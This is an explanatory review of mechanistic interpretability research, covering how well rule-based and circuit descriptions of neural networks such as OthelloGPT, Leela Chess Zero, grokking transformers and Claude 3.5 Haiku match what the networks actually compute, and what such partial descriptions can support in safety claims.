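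The researchers then tested whether the neurons do what the trees predict. A square can become a legal move through different lines, such as a diagonal or a row. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose one line and switched off the neurons that the trees linked to it. They measured the effect in positions with that line and in control positions where a different line made the same square legal. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board.

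| After switching off the neurons | Positions with the chosen line | Control positions |
|---|---|---|
| Square keeps less than 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Square keeps less than 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly have more to do with their own line than with another. But in about two thirds of the positions where their own line was present, the square kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved. Some of the remaining probability could also be due to a third line that made the square legal, because they selected positions by the presence or absence of only two lines.

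The network's accuracy hardly changed in this experiment, but accuracy can miss large changes in the probabilities of individual moves. If ten moves are legal, OthelloGPT should give each a probability of about 10% and every illegal move almost zero. A legal move could fall from 10% to 1% and still rank above all the illegal ones, so a test of whether the ten highest-ranked moves are legal would not detect the change.

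A student project gives evidence against the simplest version of the local-rules account. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) started from neurons that seemed to detect when particular discs change colour. One neuron appeared to respond when a disc on H7, G6 or F5 enclosed a line that ended at C2. Maar listed every rule of this form, varying the end square, the direction and the number of discs in between, and used 10,000 games to match neurons to rules.

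Maar's test was harder to pass than Singh and colleagues'. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons matched to the rules that applied and set every other neuron in the layer to its average activity. If the rules captured the calculation, the remaining neurons should still have marked the right discs as flipped. They did no better than a layer with every neuron set to its average, except in the later layers, where the rules matched so many neurons that much of the layer was left unchanged.

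Maar had expected the experiment to succeed. Two example positions had each depended on a single neuron, and one of them had passed the same ablation test. The later failure shows that a few clear examples can be a poor guide to the rest of a network. Maar calls the result only "mild evidence" against the idea that single neurons follow readable rules, since the project tested one family of rules and its code may have contained a bug. A loose standard for matching neurons to rules could also have spoiled the test.

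The two studies are compatible. Singh and colleagues found their best rules in the layers that choose legal moves, while Maar examined how the network updates the board. They also ran different tests. Switching off a neuron shows whether the network needs it, while switching off everything except the rule-following neurons shows whether they can do the work alone. A neuron can be necessary even if the rule-following group can't do the work alone, because neurons outside the group may normally correct or complete what it does.

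Maar also found that many attention heads seem to carry each disc's colour over from earlier moves, using a weighted average rather than separate if-then rules. The average gives more weight to recent moves and to moves at which the disc changed colour. A simplified version of this mechanism gave the same colour as the real attention layers for about 82% of discs. The average gives the wrong colour when the weights favour the wrong move, so a description of the mechanism has to include the weights as well as the fact that the heads copy colours.

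### Looking two moves ahead in chess

In the arithmetic and Othello examples, many components act on the same answer, and their effects partly add up. Effects can also combine in sequence, as in a chess network where one part computes something that another part then uses.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the researchers used only its network, which suggests a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. A network could in principle do this using only rules about the current position, such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight". The researchers looked for signs that this network also represents future moves.

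They count each player's turn as one move. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The first move makes sense only because of the third. The researchers slightly changed the position so that a different move became best, then copied the network's activity from the changed position into the original run, one square at a time. If later moves play no part in the network's choice of the knight move, the activity stored at h4 should have no special importance for that choice.

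Across 22,500 puzzles, replacing the layer 10 activity at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) A reduction of 1.88 is the same as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity at the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

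Two further experiments support the same conclusion. One attention head often moves information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Blocking this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than blocking all 4,095 other connections in the same head. The researchers also trained a simple readout to find the landing square of the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

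A list of rules about the present position would leave out this step. The network's choice of first move depends on what it has computed about the third, much as a rule in a production system can depend on a fact that another rule has added to working memory. Adding up votes for each first move would therefore describe the calculation only if the votes already took the third move into account.

Jenner and colleagues' evidence comes from puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not, chosen because they are more likely to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker for the rest. The researchers don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, they don't have a full account of how it does so, and they didn't test whether it compares several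 lines of play. The network may use rules of thumb in quiet positions and look-ahead in sharp ones. If so, a full description would also have to include how it combines the two.

### When one component stands in for another

Most of these experiments switch components off to find out what they contribute. Adding the separate results together can give the wrong total even when each result is correct.

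*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides the ways components can combine into three types. In an AND gate, the output needs both components. In an OR gate, either is enough. In an ADDER gate, each contributes its own share. The table shows what happens with two components, A and B, that each supply 1 when on.

| Type | Fall in output with only A off | Fall with only B off | Fall with both off | Rise when A comes back on and B stays off |
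|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The separate falls add up to the joint fall only for the ADDER gate. For the AND gate, their sum is larger than the joint fall. For the OR gate, their sum is zero, even though the two components together produce the gate's entire output. The differences between the sums and the joint falls are interaction terms.

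The last column represents experiments in which researchers start from a disturbed run and restore one component, rather than disturbing one component in a normal run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* proves that disturbing components can't recover complete OR gates and that restoring them can't recover complete AND gates. Suppose researchers go through a network and discard every component whose removal makes no difference. At an OR gate, they discard A because B is still there. Once A is gone, removing B does make a difference, so they keep it. The resulting circuit omits A but can still reproduce the network's normal behaviour perfectly. If someone then removes B from the full network, expecting the task to fail, the network will still perform it using A.

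Researchers have found spare components like this in language models. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers switched those heads off, other heads that had done little of this copying, which they called backup heads, took over part of it. A year later, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a more general effect, which they called self-repair. When they ablated an attention layer, later layers compensated for part of the loss.

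The running total still adds up exactly in such cases, but the amounts that go into it change. Suppose head A normally contributes 3 to the logit of "Mary" and head B contributes 0.5, for a total of 3.5. With A off, B's contribution rises to 2.5. The three possible ablations then give these results:

- Switching off A lowers the total from 3.5 to 2.5, a fall of 1.
- Switching off B lowers it from 3.5 to 3, a fall of 0.5.
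- Switching off both lowers it from 3.5 to 0, a fall of 3.5.

The separate falls add up to 1.5, less than half of the joint fall. Ablating A alone is also misleading, because it suggests that A supplies only 1 of the 3.5, when A normally supplies 3.

A threshold can make components look redundant even when no repair takes place. In the arithmetic experiments, the model answers correctly as long as the correct number has the highest logit. If that number leads by 3 and two heuristics each contribute 2 to the lead, removing either one leaves a lead of 1 and the answer stays correct, but removing both makes it wrong. The heuristics therefore combine like an ADDER gate in their effect on the logits but like an OR gate in their effect on the answer. So the limited drop in accuracy that Nikankin and colleagues saw when they removed one type of heuristic doesn't show that other neurons changed to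 compensate.

### Predicting joint ablations with a sum

These examples show that sums can fail, but not how often they do in a large network. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) measured how well a plain sum predicts the effect of removing many components at once. They worked mostly with networks that classify images, and divided each network into thousands of components, such as the filters that detect local patterns.

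Their method takes one image at a time:

1. Switch off a random 5% or 10% of the components and record the margin, which is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong class.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random sets.
3. Give every component a score, chosen so that adding a constant and the scores of the components still on comes as close as possible to the recorded margins.
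4. Use the scores to predict the margin for new random sets.

Shah and colleagues report the correlation between the predicted and actual margins, averaged over many images. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The last column gives the squared correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation that the sum accounts for.

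| Network and method | Components | Share switched off | Average correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (ResNet-18), fitted scores | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 | 55% |
| Larger image network (ResNet-50), fitted scores | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 42% |
| Larger image network (ResNet-50), effects of removing each component alone | 22,720 | 5% | 0.34 | 12% |

So a sum predicts much better than chance, although Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reason in advance to expect this of networks with so many interactions. The predictions for the small network got only a little worse when they switched off more components than they had when fitting the sum. With 15% switched off, the correlation was 0.68. They report that the method also gives useful predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

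The last two rows of the table both add up component scores, but the scores mean different things. In the last row, each score comes from removing one component while all the others are on. In the row above it, the scores are fitted to runs in which hundreds of other components are off too, so they partly reflect how components stand in for one another.

Suppose an OR gate outputs 1 unless components A and B are both off, and each is off in 10% of the runs, independently of the other. Removing either one alone has no effect, so their separate scores are 0 and the sum predicts that removing both is harmless. The best-fitting scores are 0.1 each, which predict a fall of 0.2 when both are off, but the actual fall is 1. If each component were off in half of the runs, the best-fitting scores would rise to 0.5 each. Their sum would then correctly predict the effect of removing both, but each score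 would wrongly predict that removing one component alone lowers the output by 0.5.

A component's fitted score is therefore an average over the experiment's conditions and can change when they do. The scores can still be good enough to act on. Shah and colleagues used them to pick out eight of the larger network's 22,720 components. Removing those eight cut the network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with little change in its overall accuracy.

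Turning off random sets of components is a weak test of whether their separate effects can be summed, because a random set seldom contains all the components that back each other up. When 5% of the components are off, a particular pair is off together in only about one run in 400. A sum can therefore predict the effect of most random sets fairly well and still be badly wrong when a component and its backup are both off.

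Each set of scores also applies to only one image. For the larger network, Shah and colleagues ran 100,000 ablations on each image to get its scores. The sum can then predict what the network will do with that image when parts of the network are removed, but not what the intact network will do with an image that nobody has run through it.

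## Replacing a whole network with its description

Shah and colleagues' sums predict what happens when parts of a network are removed. A harder test of a description is to run it in place of the network and compare their outputs. The residual is whatever the network does that the description leaves out. Its size depends on whether the description has to match only the network's top answer, the exact scores behind that answer, or the network's overall accuracy.

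### Questioning a network until an automaton fits

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to replace recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, with descriptions of them. After each symbol, the network computes a new state, a list of numbers, from the old state and the symbol. The description is usually a finite automaton, which also moves from state to state but has a fixed number of states. The following automaton accepts any string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row.

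| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepts if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 0 just read | One 0 | No 0 | yes |
| One 0 just read | Two 0s | No 0 | yes |
| Two 0s just read | Failed | No 0 | yes |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | no |

Each entry in the middle columns is a rule, and exactly one applies at every step, so an automaton meets all four conditions for partial rules to add up.

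Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the trained network as a teacher for an older learning algorithm called L\*. The algorithm builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question:

1. Does the network accept this string?
2. Does this automaton accept exactly the strings that the network accepts? If not, what is a string on which they differ?

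Running the network answers the first question. The second is much harder, because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of the network's states into regions and build a second, rougher automaton that treats each region as one state. If the two automata classify a string differently, running it through the network shows which one is wrong. If it is L\*'s automaton, L\* uses the string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. If it is the rougher one, the researchers' program splits a region in two. The process stops when the two automata classify every string the same way. Every counterexample is genuine, but both automata could still misclassify the same strings, so agreement between them doesn't prove that either matches the network.

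The method found the correct automaton for all seven small languages in a standard benchmark, including the one in the table, in under two seconds each. It also worked on harder languages that needed ten states and three symbols. The extracted automata matched their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings on average, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) later extracted faithful automata for all seven benchmark languages with a different method, described in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*.

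Weiss and colleagues failed to extract an accurate automaton from a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, although the network was right on all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, their method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. After about three minutes, L\* produced an automaton with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training examples was close to random, and the next revision timed out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. The rule "It accepts email addresses and rejects other strings" was true of all 42,000 examples, but it described the network's overall behaviour poorly.

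A version of the method that looked for counterexamples by sampling random strings found none in the same 400 seconds, apart from one the researchers had supplied at the start.

### Does the automaton belong to the network or to the observer?

In the 1990s, Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raised two objections to extracting automata from neural networks. One is that extraction can treat different states as the same. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction methods usually group states whose numerical values are close, but close states can lead to very different outputs later.

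One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at each step and keeps only the fractional part. It outputs A if the value is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is higher. Starting from 0.300 and from 0.301, it gives the same output for eight values in a row. The ninth values are 0.800 and 0.056, so one run outputs C and the other A. An automaton that treated 0.300 and 0.301 as one state could not determine which output comes next. Dividing the values into smaller regions would only delay the problem, because the gap between two nearby starting points doubles at every step. Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three state units. He started it from 1,000 nearly identical states, and after 17 steps some runs gave one output and some the other.

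Kolen's other objection is that the extracted machine depends on how the observer measures the network. Imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. One turn might give "rrrlll" or "rrrrlll", with the two counts never differing by more than one. A machine that recognizes the sequences from wheels of many different speeds has to compare two counts of any size. It can do so with a stack, adding an item for each "r" and removing one for each "l".

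If the observer adds a middle region, "c", one turn gives sequences such as "rrrcccll". The machine now has to compare three counts, which it can't do with a single stack. The wheels haven't changed, but the observer has moved them to a more complex class in the standard classification of formal languages. Kolen concluded that only the researcher's bias makes a network equivalent to a finite automaton.

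The method of Weiss and colleagues partly answers this. It uses regions to search for counterexamples, but the final automaton has to match the network's own decision to accept or reject, which the network's designers built in. Each state in that automaton exists because the network treats particular strings differently. The objection about nearby states remains, since some networks may need more states than any finite automaton has. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned to predict languages no finite automaton can process.

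Weiss and colleagues found a case like this when they trained networks on balanced brackets, which can be nested to any depth. Each automaton that L\* produced handled brackets only up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. The final automaton for one network gave the same answer as the network on 99.98% of about 44,600 training strings, but followed the bracket rule only to depth eight. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

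This matters when someone keeps the network and relies on the automaton to predict what the network will do, though Kolen conceded that it doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a working automaton and plans to throw the network away.

### A transformer that adds by rotating

One of the most complete descriptions of a trained network is of a small transformer with one layer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to add almost all of the other pairs correctly too.

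Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into angles and adds the angles. The calculation has three steps:

1. For several whole numbers k, the network represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does the same for b.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), as in the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
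3. It gives each possible answer c a score that is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the values of k.

A cosine is highest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113. With k = 1 alone, the answers next to the right one would have a cosine of 0.998, almost as high. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours each score about −2.

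The researchers then replaced parts of the network with formulas and measured the loss, a penalty for giving the right answer too little probability.

| Replacement | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons, replaced by formulas that each use one value of k | rises 3%, with no change in accuracy |
| Feed-forward activity, keeping only the parts that depend on the sine and cosine of w(a + b) | falls 77% |
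| All the answer scores, replaced by a weighted sum of five cosines | falls about 80% |

In the last two rows, the description does the task better than the network. This is good evidence that the network adds in this way, but it also means that the description and the network differ. A pocket calculator would have an even lower loss, but it wouldn't describe the network. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The remaining 5%, the residual, on balance makes the network slightly worse at addition.

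This residual matters only to users who need the exact probabilities rather than just the top answer. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can run it on all of them and see where the description fails. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

### Turning a description into a guarantee

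When there are too many inputs to check, we can sometimes still use a description of the network to prove something about all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

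Each network's one attention head has a short description. It pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 21 and 20, the 21 gets about 77% of the attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in fewer than 0.02% of inputs.

To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that takes the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. One way to do this is to split each score into a part that the description explains and a remainder. If the explained part puts the right answer 5 points ahead and the remainder can change the lead by at most 3, the network must be right. If the remainder could change the lead by 6, the program has to count the network's answer as wrong, even if it is right. Gross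 and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which every unexplained part takes its worst possible value.

Two extreme proofs need no understanding of the network. One runs it on every input and gets the exact accuracy. The other claims only that the accuracy is at least zero. A good description should allow a proof that is much shorter than the first and says much more than the second. These are some of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried:

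| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the description, with the tightest estimates of the remainder | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use more of the description, with much cruder estimates | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs made from the numbers in a longer list, it must also be right on the whole list. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 points. The last two proofs need even less computation, but they have to assume the worst about more of the network. The guarantee gets weaker from one row to the next even though the networks don't get any worse.

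The unexplained parts weaken the guarantee so much because a proof can't assume that they cancel out. Suppose a score includes 100 small unexplained terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If they vary independently and evenly over that range, their total is typically about 0.6 in size. Without proof that they are independent, the program has to allow for a total of 10, which would be enough to reverse a lead of 5.

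When one weight matrix feeds into another, errors can grow faster than they would in a sum. Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices that the head uses to compute attention. Their worst-case estimate for the three small errors combined was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. Arguments about the typical case could avoid this problem, but they would not be proofs.

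### A hundred networks that fit two partial descriptions

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can be used to grade an explanation regardless of how researchers arrived at it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to compare rival explanations of the same kind of network. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must work out the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

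Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two ways. One team noticed that each neuron uses entries from a single type of matrix that represents the rearrangements. The other noticed that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into groups and responds almost equally to all members of a group. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and found that both observations held in every one, but neither explained precisely how the neurons combine to give the answer. When they turned the second explanation into a proof, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks. They also couldn't get a useful guarantee from the first explanation, which left part of the calculation unexplained.

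They then worked out how the neurons fit together. In their account, the neurons come in sets, with one neuron for each pair of vectors from a short list. A complete set's total contribution depends only on how the proposed answer relates to the right one, whatever the two inputs are. An idealised network of this kind needs only one test, because it treats every input alike. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one.

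This account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. For most of the others, the guarantee was close to zero. Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks and found that 45 didn't fit the account, for example because some pairs in a set had no neuron. The networks differed in how their neurons combined, even though all 100 had the same design and task and both partial descriptions were true of each.

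A poor guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because the guarantee also depends on how someone turns the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic about the earlier explanations. But the usual alternative, intervening on the network, can support a false explanation. The second explanation's proponents had supported it with interventions on their own network. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true, the results still appeared to support it.

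### Running a language model on features

Nobody has proofs like these for a large language model, but researchers can replace part of one and see how often its predictions stay the same. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A cross-layer transcoder replaced the feed-forward parts of each model. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes activity with a few active features at a time. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas the transcoder takes the input to the feed-forward parts and estimates their output. Each feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the estimated output of that layer and all later ones. The estimate for layer 5 is the sum of contributions from active features in layers 1 to 5. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research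 model and 30 million for Haiku.

The replacement model keeps the original attention layers and uses the transcoder's estimates in place of the feed-forward outputs. With the largest transcoder for the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The team chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, to avoid tokens that are too easy to predict. The figure might therefore be quite different on ordinary text, and it doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes.

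Small errors matter because each layer works on the output of the ones before. If each of 17 layers had a 4% chance of an error that changes the final token, only about half of the predictions would stay the same. Real errors are a matter of degree, and later layers may correct some of them, as in self-repair. But the replacement model also runs the transcoder on activity that already contains the replacement model's own errors, and the transcoder wasn't trained on such activity.

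To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a second version, the local replacement model, with two additions:

- **Error terms.** For each layer and each token, they add whatever the features got wrong. If the real output is 10 and the features supply 8, the error term is 2.
- **Fixed attention patterns.** They run the original model on the prompt, record how much attention each position pays to the others, and use those values. They also fix the quantities that rescale the vectors.

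The local model matches the original exactly on that prompt because the researchers ran the original and filled in every gap. On another prompt, the features might supply 9 when the real output is 7, so the error term would have to be −2, but nobody can know that without running the original again. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features would predict the model's output on a new prompt.

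The advantage is that the effects of features on one another now add up. Each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the error terms, and the feature is active if this sum passes a threshold. Researchers can draw the contributions as a graph and trace how the model arrived at an answer. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for the words' first letters, which lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

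The word "National" has almost no effect in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. The graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. In the GPT-2 example where "twitter" suppressed a feature for web addresses, most of the effect came from a shift in attention. A graph that holds attention fixed would show the result of that shift but not its cause. The graph also doesn't explain its error terms, because nothing in it leads into them.

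A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the team prunes it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes often remain. Anthropic's companion study of Haiku reported that such graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

Matching the original model's outputs also doesn't show that the local model works in the same way. The two can agree on one input and still respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

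They also looked for connections between features that hold across prompts, which would come closer to general rules. These were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt. The weights contain many connections between features that have little to do with each other, and most of these don't matter on a given prompt because the features aren't active together. The general connections did help explain how the model adds small numbers.

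### Splitting up the weights instead

Error terms arise because a transcoder only approximates the network. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others proposed avoiding this approximation by splitting up the weights themselves. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input.

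A second version, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, estimates how much the network needs each component on a given input. It then turns down the seemingly unnecessary components by random amounts, and training penalises any change in the output. The random amounts make the test stricter, because a component that seems unnecessary only when all the others are at full strength will eventually cause an error.

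With every component switched on, there is no residual, because the components' weights add up exactly to those of the original network. Their separate outputs need not add up to the network's output, however. If one component sends 3 to a ReLU unit and another sends −2, the unit outputs 1, but passing each value through the ReLU separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. A complete list of components therefore still needs an account of which ones act on an input and what they do together.

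The researchers developed these methods on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and the methods largely recovered those mechanisms. We can't infer from those results how large the error would be if a full-sized language model ran using only the components that seem necessary for each input.

### Networks designed to have readable rules

Another approach is to build the network so that its rules can be read off after training. An early example is RuleNet, from McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky's *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*. RuleNet learned to turn one string of four symbols into another. A typical rule is "if the first symbol belongs to category W and the third to category Y, swap the first two symbols, write 'a' in third place and copy the fourth".

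RuleNet has one condition unit for each rule. These units compete so that, ideally, only one is fully active, and that unit switches on the weights that carry out its rule. The network therefore has a built-in way to choose which rule to apply. Training alone doesn't produce weights that correspond exactly to rules, so every few thousand rounds McMillan and colleagues paused it, replaced the weights with the nearest set that did correspond to rules, added room for one more rule, and resumed training.

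In tests on four sets of rules, RuleNet and two other networks all learned the training examples perfectly. On new examples, RuleNet was right every time, while the others were right only 7–35% of the time. RuleNet's readable design improved its performance because the examples came from the kind of rules it could represent, and no input matched more than one rule.

McMillan and colleagues also tried RuleNet on a language task, working out the role of each noun in a sentence. In "the boy broke the window", the boy is the one who acts, while in "the rock broke the window", the rock is the instrument. From 152 sentences, RuleNet learned six rules, which covered 97% of those sentences and gave the right roles in 84% of 1,307 new ones. Two of the rules were "if the subject is a breaker, it is the instrument" and "if the subject is a thing, it is what the action affects". These conflict if a rock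 counts as both a breaker and a thing. McMillan and colleagues think RuleNet needed so few rules partly because it gave categories and conditions different strengths, which settled such conflicts. The six printed rules don't include those strengths, so a reader who has only the rules can't always tell which one applies.

*Learning Transformer Programs*, which Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen published in 2023, applies a similar idea to transformers. In a Transformer Program, each component reads particular named variables and writes its result to a new one instead of adding it to a shared running total, and each attention head looks at a single position. After training, researchers can automatically convert the network into a Python program that computes the same function. The program leaves out none of the network's behavior, but it can be too long for anyone to understand as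 a whole. Transformer Programs did about as well as standard transformers of similar size on many small tasks, such as sorting short lists, but fell behind on some of them as the inputs got longer.

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a looser restriction. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each unit therefore connected to few others. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

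Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. To test a circuit, they fixed each part of the model outside it at that part's average activity and checked that the model could still do the task. The circuits cover only the few tasks they chose, so the rest of the model's behaviour remains undescribed.

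### Size, task, architecture and standard

Small networks are easier to replace with a description, mostly because researchers can examine every weight and often every input, but small size isn't enough. Wu and colleagues' 100 networks were all the same size and differed only in their random starting weights, yet one account fitted about half of them.

The choice of task matters at least as much. People already knew exact methods for adding on a clock, finding the largest of four numbers and recognising the benchmark languages, so they knew roughly what to look for. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) covers other operations in modular arithmetic. These are harder to analyse exactly because some of them have no method that can be written as a formula, and neither does predicting ordinary text.

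Simpler weights don't necessarily make a network easier to describe. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) trained networks on modular addition with each weight restricted to two or three possible values. These networks learned much the same method as ordinary ones, and the added noise made them, if anything, harder to interpret. RuleNet, Transformer Programs and sparse transformers address selection and combination directly by restricting which parts can affect each other, whereas limiting weight values leaves all the connections in place.

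Whether a description succeeds depends on the standard used to judge it. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" describes Gross and colleagues' networks almost perfectly if the test is to name the right answer, but some proofs built on the same idea guarantee only near-zero accuracy. It also matters whether the description still relies on the original network. The local replacement model matches its original exactly, but only with error terms and attention patterns that come from running the original on the same prompt. An extracted automaton runs without the network once it is finished, so its 99.8% agreement on new strings is the more impressive result.

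## What a partial description supports in testing, editing and safety claims

Whether a partial description is good enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Anthropic's replacement model gave the same top prediction as the original model on only half of the test prompts, but its features could still help explain how the original reached a particular answer.

### Presence and absence

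Consider two statements about a language model:

- When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model uses a feature for Texas to reach the answer, Austin.
- The model never helps anyone make a nerve agent.

The statement about Texas is a presence claim, and an experiment on one prompt can support it. If researchers replace the Texas feature with one for California and the answer changes to Sacramento, they have good evidence that the model uses the Texas feature on that prompt. They don't need to know how it handles unrelated prompts. The statement about nerve agents is an absence claim. It covers every prompt anyone could write, so a single exception refutes it.

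Claims that a network contains a feature can also be wrong. Chris Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of a network that recognises dogs in pictures. One layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and the next combines them into a dog's head. A simple classifier trained on the earlier layer will identify dogs very accurately, because those features together predict a dog. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the earlier layer already contains a dog detector. Even a successful intervention shows only that the network uses a mechanism on the tested prompts. The network might still work without that mechanism, because a backup component might take over.

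Researchers can use a description of a network to show that it never produces a certain behaviour on a set of inputs, but only if the description applies to every input in the set and whatever it leaves out is too weak to produce the behaviour on any of them. They have done this for networks that pick the largest of four numbers, but not for a large language model.

Random testing can support the claim that a behaviour is rare, but not that it never occurs. If it occurs on one prompt in a million, a service that handles a billion prompts a day will produce it about a thousand times a day. The rate may be higher in actual use, because people who want a forbidden answer don't choose their prompts at random.

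Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. In the 2025 interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said he saw no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees" some people want. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, described a more modest hope of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps.

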